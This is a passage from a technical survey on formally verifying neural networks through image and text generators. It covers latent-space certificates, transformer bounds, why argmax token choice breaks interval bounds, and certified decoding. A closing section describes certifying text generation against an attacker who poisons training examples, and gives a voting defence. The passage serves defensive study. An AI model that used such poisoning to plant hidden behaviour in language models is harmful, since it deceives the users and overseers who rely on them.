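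Refining the sigmoids gives the largest radius in every row, but most of the gain over linear bounds comes from the ReLU search. Refinement increases the radius by about 5% to 13% over the search alone. At these radii, refinement took one to just over three minutes on average, compared with 8 to 76 seconds for the search alone. The radii are smaller with the larger generators, but their bounds aren't necessarily looser, because each generator has its own σ(x).

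A radius of 0.15 is also small compared with the spread of codes. If each of the eight latent numbers follows a standard normal distribution, even a box that allows 0.15 in every coordinate contains only about 4 codes in 100 million. That figure probably understates the range of images covered, since shear is a single quantity and some of the eight numbers may hardly affect the picture. Still, proofs become rarer as the ball grows. With the largest MNIST networks, Wu and colleagues certified 76 of 100 digits against shear at δ = 0.1, 4 at δ = 0.2 and none at δ = 0.5. For changes in brightness, they certified 89 even at δ = 0.5. For fog on CIFAR-10, the counts at the same three radii were 84, 64 and 11.

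Training also affects these numbers. Wu and colleagues compared classifiers trained by different methods to label sheared digits. Two of them scored 78.7% and 79.5% on the generator's output, yet at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified 37.0% of the test digits for one and 73.8% for the other. A classifier whose training took the shift into account reached 86.6%. All the networks are small, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet handle popular image classifiers such as ResNet.

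### One encoder for the classifier and the generator

The decoder makes the proof computationally demanding because it expands a few latent numbers into thousands of pixels, which the classifier then reduces to a few scores. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* proposes AuditAI, which leaves the pixels out of the proof. An encoder E turns an image into a latent code. One branch decodes this code back into an image, and another classifies the code with five fully connected layers. The verifier puts a box or ball around a code and propagates bounds through only those five layers. The decoder shows people what the region contains.

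AuditAI trains the classifier to have bounds tight enough for this proof to succeed. Its training objective adds together the ordinary classification error, the generator's own objective, and a penalty calculated from the bounds. To calculate the penalty, the system treats the lowest possible score of the right class and the highest possible score of every other class as the classifier's output.

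The shorter proof allows much larger generators than Wu and colleagues could use. The experiments cover photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, chest X-rays, faces and pictures of towers. The verified error is the share of test images for which the verifier can't prove that the classifier gives the right label throughout the region. On ImageNet, it was 20% at a latent radius of 0.005 and 89% at 0.02. For detecting pneumonia in X-rays, it was 12% at a radius of 1 and 43% at a radius of 2. Each generator has its own latent scale, so radii can't be compared between datasets. Crowd workers who saw pairs of real and generated X-rays for two seconds each could barely tell them apart up to a radius of 1, but identified the real one more than 70% of the time at a radius of 4 or more.

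According to the paper's introduction, AuditAI tolerates 25% larger pixel changes on ImageNet than a method trained directly on pixel changes, at a verified accuracy of 88% for both. The results section gives 20%, at a verified *error* of 88%, which means both methods fail to certify 88 images in 100. At a verified error of 50%, the advantage is 17%.

The certificate also has a different meaning. The original property was C(G(z)) = y for every code z in S. AuditAI proves instead that

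C(x) = y for every image x with E(x) in S.

If the encoder maps a photograph of a turned head into S, the guarantee applies to that photograph, even if the decoder renders turned heads badly. But no proof shows that the encoder maps such photographs into S. The two properties would coincide only if encoding a decoded image always returned the original code, and the match is rarely exact.

AuditAI loses some of the guarantee again at deployment. Each proof covers a range of codes around one training image. The system averages these ranges over the training set, widens the result by a standard deviation, and gives the user one range for each latent feature. A new image's code can fall within all of these final ranges and still lie outside every region covered by a proof. A user who needs a strict guarantee would have to run the verifier again around that code.

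### Adding an encoder to an existing network

AuditAI requires control over how the classifier is built, but *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) starts from an existing classifier. An LVM, or latent variable model, links images to latent codes through an encoder and a decoder. An LVM-based specification uses a set of latent codes to describe the inputs to check.

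They split the classifier in two. The early layers turn an image into a list of features, and the remaining layers, the task head, turn the features into a label. After the early layers they attach a new encoding head, which maps the features to a latent code and can be run backwards. A decoder learns to reconstruct images from these codes. To check a latent region, the verifier sends it back through the encoding head to get a set of features, then sends that set forward through the task head. One linear layer was enough for the encoding head in their experiments, so the proof may involve fewer than a hundred activations even when the whole classifier has tens of thousands.

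A direct comparison used pipelines of both kinds for classifiers that predict gender from a photograph of a face. Each pipeline had to prove that the classifier's label stays the same on 100 segments of codes that represent a flip of the head.

| Image size | What the proof passes through | Activations | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | Small decoder and whole classifier | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
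| 64×64 | Deeper decoder and whole classifier | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
| 64×64 | ResNet-18 decoder and whole classifier | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| 64×64 | Encoding head (32 numbers) and task head | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 128×128 | ResNet-18 decoder and whole classifier | 475,000 | 0 | 21 | 79 | – |
| 128×128 | Encoding head (392 numbers) and task head | 648 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 1.9 |

Verification is faster without the decoder. With the encoding head, Hanspal and Lomuscio also verified ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 classifiers of traffic signs and household objects, usually in two to five seconds per proof. The two kinds of pipeline check different inputs, so their counts of proved and refuted segments should be compared more carefully. A classifier may fail on a decoder's blurred faces but pass on the features that correspond to the same codes.

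The counterexamples give an idea of how large this mismatch is. When the verifier found a code that the task head mislabels, Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded it and gave the image to the full classifier. For faces, the classifier mislabeled only 34% of these images, compared with 85% for traffic signs. A short local search around the code then found a failing image in nearly every case. Conversely, a region with a valid proof could contain a code whose decoded image the classifier mislabels.

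All the results in the table concern segments. Hanspal and Lomuscio also varied single latent dimensions that they had trained to control one feature, such as the viewing angle, and for many images they proved that the label held over almost the whole range. Balls that allow every latent number to change were far harder to certify. With 32-dimensional latent spaces, the largest radius at which they could prove anything was 0.01, and the proof succeeded for fewer than 10% of the balls. A ball that includes every direction may well contain codes for another class, so the failures need not be due to loose bounds.

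The method is faster, but it assumes that the features still contain enough information to reconstruct the image. The last layers of a classifier may have discarded everything irrelevant to the label, such as the pose. In that case, one must either retrain the original network or attach the encoding head to an earlier layer, which adds layers to the proof and dimensions to the latent space. As with AuditAI, the guarantee covers the images that the encoder places in the region. Hanspal and Lomuscio test whether these are the intended images by encoding the intermediate poses between two images and measuring their distance from the segment. The distances are small for most pairs, but this is evidence from samples, not a proof.

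### From a latent radius to a pixel radius

One can also keep the decoder but summarise it with a single number, its sensitivity. The formal name is the Lipschitz constant: the largest ratio, within a given region, between a change in the output and the change in the code that caused it. Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, measure the change in the code by its largest coordinate and the change in the image by the sum over all pixels. If L is an upper bound on the constant, any two codes in the region satisfy

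‖G(z) − G(z′)‖₁ ≤ L · ‖z − z′‖∞.

All codes within r of z therefore decode to images within L·r of G(z). Suppose another method has proved that the classifier gives the same label to every image within pixel distance R of G(z). Then every code within R/L of z also decodes to an image with that label, provided these codes lie in the region where L is valid. L needs to be computed only once for the generator and can then be used with any classifier.

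The constant L limits how far the pixels move but doesn't capture that they move together, as the toy decoder from the first section shows. Both of its pixels depend on z₁ − 2z₂. If each latent number changes by at most r, this expression changes by at most 3r, so the two pixels together change by at most 6r, and L = 6. At the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5), the image is (0.5, 1.5) and the score p₂ − p₁ + 1 is 2. The score can't change by more than the two pixels do in total, so it stays above zero as long as 6r < 2. This certifies codes within 1/3 of the centre, although the label is correct up to r = 0.5 and beyond.

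For a real generator, calculating the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. Jordan and Dimakis obtain an upper bound in two passes. The forward pass carries a zonotope through the network to find which ReLUs are certainly on (slope 1), certainly off (slope 0) or undecided (any slope from 0 to 1) over the region. The backward pass carries another zonotope through the layers in reverse, multiplying by the possible slopes, as in backpropagation. The resulting set contains every rate at which the output can change over the region, and the largest rate in the set gives the bound.

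They used latent regions of radius 0.05 to test this on variational autoencoders and on generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose generators are trained to produce outputs that a second network can't tell from real data. For their smallest autoencoder of handwritten digits, the average bound was 681. Multiplying by 0.05 gives an output radius of 34, or about 0.04 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is tight enough to be useful. For their largest autoencoder, the bound was 6,560, which gives a radius of about 0.42 per pixel. An earlier method based on intervals gave a bound of 57 million for the same network. For a convolutional GAN, the new bound was 434,000, which gives an output radius of 21,700. This bound is valid but gives no information, because two images of digits with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 784.

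All the bounds took about ten seconds or less to compute. They are also proven upper bounds, unlike the constant that Yuan and colleagues estimated from sampled inputs for GCert.

### How far verification through image generators scales

The annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, includes a benchmark for generators. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a generator that takes a distance and four noise values and produces an image of 32×32 or 64×64 pixels. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The verifier must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance while all five inputs vary within small ranges. Some versions use convolutional networks, and others use a vision transformer. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025)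 describes the same benchmark with the same image and latent dimensions.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a numerical weakness that affects verifiers of all kinds of network. Many verifiers treat networks as if they computed with exact real numbers, but networks run with rounded ones, and the rounding depends on the software and the order of operations. A counterexample very near the boundary between two answers may therefore be valid on one machine and invalid on another. The 2026 competition standardized the software that checks counterexamples, which makes the results reproducible but doesn't remove the discrepancy.

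Recent work on vehicles tends to make the generator small enough to verify. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) first trains a convolutional GAN with ten latent numbers, then trains a simpler network to copy it, because the copy takes much less computation to verify. The images are greyscale and measure 8×16, which gives 128 pixels, the same number that Katz and colleagues used in 2021. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) joins a decoder to a driving controller and divides the latent space into convex polytopes, each paired with a set of driving actions that the controller should choose.

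*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the latent noise altogether, so its generator produces one image for each state of the vehicle. The verified ranges of the controller's output were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN that had two latent numbers in a range of only ±0.08. The set of states that the vehicle might reach over time was 2 to 637 times smaller, because looseness at one moment carries over into the next. The paper attributes much of the GAN's looseness to background pixels that vary with the latent numbers but are irrelevant to driving. However, a generator with one image per state can't represent changes in light or weather unless the state includes them, and representing such changes was a main reason for using a generator.

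None of these generators is a diffusion model, although many current image generators are. A diffusion model turns noise into an image by running a denoising network many times. Bounds would have to pass through every run, and any looseness in the bounds on one run's output would enlarge the input region for the next.

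## Why choosing a token by argmax defeats interval and linear bounds

A text decoder also runs many times, but verification is already difficult within a single run. Computing a transformer's logits loosens the bounds, as it would in an image network, and better bounding methods help. Choosing the token with the highest logit, the argmax, makes the output jump when the top token changes, and tighter bounds on the logits don't remove that jump.

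### Looseness inside a transformer

Attention in a transformer layer combines information from different positions in a sentence. For each pair of positions, the layer multiplies a "query" vector from one by a "key" vector from the other, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products to get a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average a third set of vectors. If the input is uncertain, both factors in each product are uncertain. The networks in the earlier sections multiply uncertain numbers only by fixed weights, so the bounding rules for those networks don't cover this case.

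Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, enclose each product between two planes. If x lies between lₓ and uₓ, and y lies between l_y and u_y, then

l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·u_y.

The left-hand inequality holds because (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) is never negative. Suppose both numbers range from −1 to 1. The lower plane is then −x − y − 1, which is exact wherever x or y equals −1, but at x = y = 1 it gives −3, while the true product is 1. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) adds a second lower plane, x + y − 1, which is exact wherever x or y equals 1. Every weighted average of the two planes is also a valid bound, so the method uses gradient descent to choose the weights that give the best final result.

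Bounding the exponentials, sum and division in softmax separately loses the fact that the attention weights sum to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5, and 0.2 to 0.4. The lower ends add up to 1, so the only possible weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the ranges alone would allow the second weight to equal the first.

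*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) offers tighter bounds for softmax itself. Liu and colleagues combined these bounds with their own planes on a three-layer model, which improved the lower bound on the classifier's margin by 1.6% on average.

Layer normalisation causes more trouble. It subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. If a coordinate's range includes zero after the subtraction, the lower bound on its square is zero. When this happens to many coordinates, the lower bound on the standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it gives an enormous upper bound. Shi and colleagues removed the division from their models, with little effect on accuracy. In a one-layer classifier of Yelp reviews, this raised the average radius they could certify from 0.019 to 0.483. Liu and colleagues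 also left out the division in their standard models, so many of the published radii come from transformers altered to make them easier to verify.

### How deep and how far published verifiers reach

Most of this work concerns text classifiers. The verifier lets the embedding of one word move anywhere within a ball and tries to prove that the label does not change. The table gives average radii from Shi and colleagues for Yelp reviews, measured as straight-line distance. The last column is the distance to the nearest real word that changes the label, so the true safe radius lies between the last two columns.

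| Layers | Certified with intervals | Certified with linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each extra layer shrinks the radius that interval bounds can certify by a factor of several hundred or more. Linear bounds do much better, but with three layers they certify only about 7% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word. Shi and colleagues did not attempt BERT, a widely used pretrained transformer, because they considered it too hard to verify tightly.

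A year later, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, used an extended zonotope to certify average radii 28 times larger than the previous best. They also certified long sentences in which every word could change to any of its synonyms. Checking each combination separately would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer.

The method of Liu and colleagues works on models with up to six layers, and also on TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four. At six layers, its radii are up to 3.6 times those from the method of Shi and colleagues. But the average time on film reviews rises from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. Liu and colleagues don't compare their radii with those of Bonaert and colleagues, so we can't tell which method certifies more. They also perturb only one word at a time.

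Zhang and colleagues report results for a much larger model, the whole of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They let every token's embedding move at once, but only by 0.001 to 0.002 in each coordinate, or 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token.

The certificates may also be unsound. Beyond the first layer, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation around the input and adds an error term. A proven formula for this term exists, but in practice Zhang and colleagues estimate it from samples and multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They describe all their certificates as sound, and a search for counterexamples in 450 cases found none. But a sampled error term can be too small, which would make the certificate wrong rather than loose.

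Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, avoid the problem by verifying only the final classification layer, since errors accumulate with depth until the bounds are too loose to be useful. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) raises the separate concern that balls around embeddings capture only word substitutions, while real edits also insert, delete and swap words.

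Bounds on the logits of a transformer that decodes text from a latent region would be just as loose, perhaps looser if the latent code affects every position. A small enough region still gives tight bounds on the logits, but shrinking the region may not help at all with the argmax.

### One region of logit space for each token

If the vocabulary has V tokens, the logits form a point in V-dimensional space. Token v has the largest logit, possibly tied, wherever ℓ[v] ≥ ℓ[u] for every other token u. Each of these V − 1 inequalities defines a half-space, and the region for v is their intersection. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which token is largest, so each region is a cone with its tip at the origin. The cones fill the space and meet only at their borders, where two or more tokens tie.

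Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, describe the same regions in terms of the hidden state h. If w_v is the row of the weight matrix W that belongs to token v, then v wins where

(w_u − w_v)·h + (b_u − b_v) < 0 for every other token u.

A translation model might have a hidden state of about 1,000 numbers and a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. The logits it can produce therefore form a thin, flat slice through the space. If the slice misses a token's cone, that token can never win. For example, if the hidden state is a single number h and three tokens have the logits h, −h and 0.2h, the third is never the highest on its own, because it always lies between the other two. More generally, if there are no added constants b, a token can't win when its weight vector lies inside the convex hull of the others,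 because its logit is then a weighted average of theirs, which can't exceed the largest of them.

Grivas and colleagues looked for such tokens in 150 public models. They found some in 13 of the 143 translation models and none in the seven language models, and the affected tokens were mostly rare fragments. A verifier therefore can't shorten the vocabulary much by deleting tokens that never win anywhere. Their exact test is a linear program that searches for an h satisfying all the inequalities, with each coordinate limited to between −100 and 100. With the much narrower bounds that hold for a single latent region, the same program would rule out every token that can't win there.

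The argmax passes on only the winning token's embedding. Two hidden states on opposite sides of the border between two tokens can be arbitrarily close, yet they lead to embeddings a fixed distance D apart. The ratio of the change in the embedding to the change in the hidden state is therefore unbounded, so the Lipschitz constant is infinite. Jordan and Dimakis's method for converting a latent radius into an output radius needs a finite constant, so it can't work across a border.

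Linear bounds have the same problem. For a ReLU whose input lies between −r and r, the usual upper line is at most r/2 above the true value, so cutting the region into smaller pieces shrinks the gap toward zero. At an argmax border, the upper line must be at least as high as the larger embedding value and the lower line at least as low as the smaller one, so the gap between the lines is never less than the difference between the two embeddings, however small the piece.

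Like argmax, max pooling picks the largest of its inputs. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) includes one zonotope verifier's rule for max pooling. If one input's lower bound is at least as high as the upper bounds of all the others, that input passes through unchanged. Otherwise, the output is an interval from the highest lower bound to the highest upper bound. This fallback works because max pooling outputs a value, and near a tie the candidates' values are almost the same. Argmax instead outputs which token has the largest logit, and two tokens with nearly equal logits can have opposite meanings.

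### When the token cannot change

Suppose a verifier has computed a lower bound L[v] and an upper bound U[v] on every logit over a latent region. The token is certain to be v throughout the region if

L[v] > U[u] for every other token u.

When this condition holds, the argmax removes looseness. Even if the bounds on the hidden state are wide, the output is exactly one embedding, so the next computation starts from a single point.

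The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because separate bounds again ignore the logits' dependence on the same code. For example, if two logits are 3z + 1 and 3z, with z between −0.5 and 0.5, their ranges are −0.5 to 2.5 and −1.5 to 1.5. These ranges overlap heavily, but the first logit is always exactly 1 higher. A better test is to bound the difference ℓ[v] − ℓ[u] and check that it stays above zero. This is easy for the final layer of a decoder, since the difference is a single affine function of h.

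Zhang and colleagues do the same inside the network to prove which position receives the most attention. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so they compare the scores directly and leave softmax out of the proof. In the first layer of a small model, the share of cases they certified was between 7.5 and more than 40 percentage points higher than with CROWN, a standard linear-bound method.

If the winning token leads its closest rival by a margin m at the centre of the region, and its lead over each rival changes by at most K per unit of distance in latent space, the token stays the same at every distance below m/K. Near a border between tokens, m approaches zero and so does the certified radius.

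If the condition held at every decoding step, the whole region would decode to one sentence, and one could just run the classifier on that sentence. But the regions worth certifying contain several sentences, and so contain borders between them.

### Three words and a failed proof

For example, a decoder might produce one word from a single latent number z between −0.1 and 0.1. Its vocabulary has three words, and each word's embedding is a single number.

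| Word | Logit | Embedding e |
|---|---|---|
| good | 1 + z | 1 |
| fine | 1 − z | 2 |
| bad | −3 | 1.5 |

The classifier computes the score |e − 1.5| − 0.25, and its answer is correct if the score is positive. The decoder chooses "good" when z is positive and "fine" when z is negative, and the two words tie at z = 0. Both words score 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so the property holds for every code in the range, however the tie is broken.

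An interval verifier computes that the logits of "good" and "fine" both lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Neither lower bound exceeds the other word's upper bound, so argmax could choose either word. The logit of "bad" is always −3, so the verifier correctly rules it out. The verifier must then pass a set of embeddings to the classifier, and the smallest convex set that contains 1 and 2 is the interval from 1 to 2. This step is sound because the interval contains both possible embeddings, but it also contains 1.5, the embedding of "bad". The classifier's score at 1.5 is −0.25, so the lower bound is negative and the proof fails.

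The bound is valid but too loose because it covers embeddings that the decoder can't produce. The score is zero or negative for every embedding from 1.25 to 1.75, which is half the interval, and the decoder can't produce any of these. Shortening the latent segment could solve this problem for the blend of two faces, but here, shrinking the range of z to ±0.001 doesn't change the interval of embeddings.

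Repeated halving may never succeed either. A verifier that halves the range from −0.1 to 0.2 never cuts exactly at z = 0, so one piece always contains the border, and the lower bound on that piece stays at −0.25. Cutting at z = 0 and treating the tie separately would work. In the toy image decoder of the first section, one round of halving was enough.

A linear method keeps z in the formulas, but this helps only away from the border. The smallest convex set containing every possible pair (z, e) is a parallelogram with corners at (−0.1, 2), (0, 2), (0.1, 1) and (0, 1). It allows only the correct embedding, 2, at z = −0.1, but everything from 1 to 2, including 1.5, at z = 0.

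The example is harsher than real models in one respect, because real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates and the straight line between two of them would rarely pass through a third. A classifier might give the right answer all along that line, in which case the relaxed proof could succeed. But classifiers are not normally trained on blends of two words, and interval methods must cover far more than the line. Their box contains every vector that takes some coordinates from one word and the rest from the other.

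The box is also large for current verifiers. It must extend from its centre by at least half the distance between two tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues certify movements of 3% to 7% of the distance from a token to its nearest neighbour. The box is therefore roughly 7 to 17 times too wide, although the comparison is approximate because they moved every token at once.

The failure comes from merging the two words into one convex set. If the verifier keeps "good" and "fine" as a list and runs the classifier on each, it can prove the property in two runs. An exact solver can make the same distinction with a yes-or-no variable for each token. Replacing the argmax with softmax would remove the jump, but the classifier's actual inputs would then be blends of words. A list works well when decoding stops after one word, but in a longer sentence each listed word can lead to a different list at the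 next step.

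## How feedback and sampling multiply the sentences to be covered

A text decoder feeds each chosen token into the next step. If a latent region allows several tokens at step 1, a verifier can follow each one separately or merge their embeddings into one set and decode from that. Following each token separately is precise, but the number of branches multiplies. Merging avoids this by keeping a single set, which grows instead.

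### Separate branches or one merged set

If r tokens are possible at each of T steps, there are r partial sentences after one step, r² after two and up to rᵀ at the end. With r = 5 and T = 20, that makes about 9.5 × 10¹³ sentences. A classifier that labelled a million per second would take three years to label them all.

This number is an upper limit. Each token choice restricts a branch to the codes that lead to it, and many branches may end up with no codes at all. But the worst case can occur even with a single latent number. Consider a decoder with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a code z between 0 and 1:

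h₁ = z, and hₜ = 2hₜ₋₁ − xₜ₋₁ at later steps

xₜ = 1 if hₜ ≥ ½, otherwise xₜ = 0

This decoder writes z in binary. Every string of 20 binary digits comes from some z, so a line segment of codes produces more than a million different sentences, even though each step uses only an affine rule and an argmax.

Another small decoder illustrates the drawback of merging. Its tokens are the integers from −10 to 10, and each token's embedding is the integer itself. Token k has the logit kh − k²/2, which is highest for the token nearest to h. The hidden state starts at h₁ = z, with z between 0.4 and 0.6, and then follows hₜ = 2hₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ₋₁.

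The region decodes to only two sentences. Codes below 0.5 give 0, 1, 0 and codes above it give 1, −1, 0. A verifier that follows both branches finds exactly these. A verifier that merges them with intervals proceeds as follows:

1. h₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so the token is 0 or 1. The merged embedding is the interval from 0 to 1.
2. h₂ lies between 2(0.4) − 2(1) = −1.2 and 2(0.6) − 2(0) = 1.2. The possible tokens are now −1, 0 and 1, and the merged embedding runs from −1 to 1.
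3. h₃ lies between 2(−1.2) − 2(1) = −4.4 and 2(1.2) − 2(−1) = 4.4. All nine tokens from −4 to 4 now seem possible, but the decoder always produces 0 here.

The interval for h has widened from 0.2 to 2.4 and then 8.8. A wider interval admits more tokens, and their wider range of embeddings widens the next interval. Linear bounds that track how the token depends on h are tighter, allowing two, three and three tokens at successive steps. They still allow a 0 at step 2, though it never occurs there, because it lies between the two tokens that do.

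A verifier could also branch on some choices and merge others. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) uses a similar division to train text classifiers to withstand edits such as swapped or inserted characters. It splits the permitted edits into those suited to search and those suited to abstraction, which covers many cases with one set. For a decoder, branching would be most useful on early tokens, since all later steps depend on them.

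### Errors that pass from step to step

Recurrent networks pass a hidden state from one timestep to the next, so their verifiers face similar growth. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) gives an example with a network that runs for two timesteps. At each timestep, one ReLU has an input that may be negative or positive. The linear bounds around the earlier ReLU leave a gap of about 0.028, which then passes through the recurrent weights. The verifier's lower bound on the right label's score is 0.18, which is below its upper bound of 0.21 on a rival's score, so the proof fails.

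Lin and Hong then split the earlier ReLU into its negative and positive cases. The two bounds become 0.27 and 0.17 in one case and 0.23 and 0.19 in the other, so the right label scores higher in both, and the later ReLU needs no split. Each uncertain ReLU they split doubles the number of cases, so their method picks the ones that contribute most to the final score and starts with the earliest timesteps.

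How fast the error grows depends on the network. Suppose each step adds an error of at most e and multiplies the error it receives by at most K. After T steps the total is at most

e(1 + K + K² + … + Kᵀ⁻¹).

Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, prove a general version of this formula for the layers of a network. If e is 0.01 and T is 20, the limit is 0.02 for K = 0.5, 0.2 for K = 1, and about 66 for K = 1.5. A network that damps its errors can still have useful bounds after many steps.

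Better bounds help too. In *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) carry sets with flat faces from one hidden state to the next in an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers. In their example with a single LSTM cell, the tightest plane for each operation gives a lower bound of −0.11 on a margin that is always positive. They prove that the margin is positive by choosing planes to suit the final margin instead. They used this method to certify classifiers of spoken words.

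Training can prevent much of the growth. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) describes an LSTM that reads 3 to 10 words and decides whether the first and last are the same. Every word in between may change to any other word in the vocabulary, so the intervals at those positions must cover every embedding. After training with interval bounds, the network reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test examples. It had learned to keep the first word in memory unchanged as it read the others.

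That result depends on a task in which the middle words don't matter. In a text decoder, the earlier words do matter, because the next word has to fit them. Shrinking the input region reduces the error at every timestep of a recurrent classifier, but it can't reduce the distance between two tokens' embeddings in a decoder.

### Sentences of different lengths

Sentences also stop at different steps. *Knowing When to Stop* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) defines the length of a greedily decoded output as the first step at which the end-of-sequence token has the highest logit. Stopping early reduces the number of possible sentences. If one of five possible tokens at each step is the end token, only four branches continue, and the maximum for 20 steps falls from 9.5 × 10¹³ to about 1.5 × 10¹² sentences.

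Merging becomes more awkward because a single merged set may contain some codes whose sentences have ended and others whose sentences continue. The classifier takes finished text as input, so the verifier needs a separate set for each possible length. If its bounds are too loose to show that the end token is chosen, it must also keep decoding up to the maximum length T, even when every real sentence ended long before.

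Wang and colleagues therefore treat length as a separate property to prove, namely that the decoder stops within K steps for every input in a region. This bound is useful because outputs can be very long. When the team randomly replaced words in a translation model's input, one output reached 312 tokens, although the original sequence had only six.

### When the whole region gives one sentence

Sometimes a region needs no branches at all. Decode its centre to get a sentence x₁, …, xₙ, where xₙ is the end token. For each step t, feed the decoder the fixed prefix x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ and let only the latent code z vary over the region S. The margin of the token xₜ is then

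mₜ(z) = ℓₜ[xₜ] − the highest logit of any other token.

If mₜ(z) > 0 for every z in S and every t from 1 to n, all codes in S decode to this one sentence. The proof is by induction:

- At step 1, every code starts from the same beginning-of-sentence token. The margin of x₁ is positive throughout S, so every code produces x₁.
- Suppose every code has produced x₁, …, xₜ₋₁. The decoder then computes its logits from exactly the prefix that we assumed for the margin mₜ. This margin is positive throughout S, so every code produces xₜ.
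- At step n, every code produces the end token and stops.

Because the prefix is fixed, each input embedding is a single point. Only the latent code is uncertain, and the bounds on the logits tighten as the region of latent codes shrinks.

Conversely, if every code gives the same sentence, every margin is positive, apart from exact ties. The certificate therefore covers exactly those regions where the text doesn't vary. In such a region, one run of the classifier settles whether C(G(z)) = y. The region of codes was meant to test how the classifier handles different wordings, but the proof is only about the decoder.

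This certificate can't cover a ball of codes that decodes to several sentences, even with tighter bounds. At the first step where the decoded sentences differ, all the codes still share a prefix, so somewhere in the ball two tokens tie and the margin is zero.

Each token has a certified radius of mₜ/K, where mₜ is its margin and K again limits how fast the margin changes with z. A sentence's certified radius is the smallest of its tokens' radii, so long sentences tend to have small radii. If K = 10 and every token has a margin of 4, the sentence's radius is 0.4. If a single token has a margin of 0.1, the radius falls to 0.01.

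### Rounding errors and poisoned training data

The same induction works when the latent code stays fixed and something else varies. For example, numerical rounding can depend on how many requests a server processes together. Kasa and colleagues prove that greedy decoding still produces the same tokens if rounding changes each logit by at most ε and the margin exceeds 2ε at every step. The factor of two is needed because the winning logit may fall by ε while a rival rises by ε.

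In one test, GPT-2 ran on three prompts, first one request at a time and then in batches of 32. In bf16, a 16-bit number format with few digits of precision, the two runs chose different tokens after 4 to 14 steps. From then on they had different prefixes, and 91 to 119 of the 128 tokens differed. In 32-bit arithmetic, the runs stayed identical for all 128 steps. The margin on the first token is a poor guide to the stability of the rest of the sentence. The prompt with the smallest starting margin, 0.017, was the last to diverge in bf16, while a prompt that started with a margin of 2.2 diverged after 9 steps.

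*Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports a similar pattern for speculative decoding, in which a model checks several drafted tokens in one pass instead of producing them one by one. The two procedures round differently. On all 90 evaluation prompts where their outputs disagreed, the margin at the first differing token was at most 0.375. The same was true on 48 prompts from another source. But 0.375 was calibrated to cover 99% of the noise measured on a set of maths problems, so a margin above it only makes a change unlikely, whereas the theorem requires a limit that always holds.

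Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, let the training data vary. An attacker may alter up to k training examples, and the certificate must show that the generated text stays the same. They divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and let the models vote on every token. In the worst case, one altered example gives the attacker full control of one model's vote. Moving a vote from the winning token to its rival reduces the gap by two, so the token is safe if

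V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1,

where V₁ and V₂ are the votes for the two most popular tokens. With 14 votes against 5, for example, the gap is 9 and the token is safe against four altered examples.

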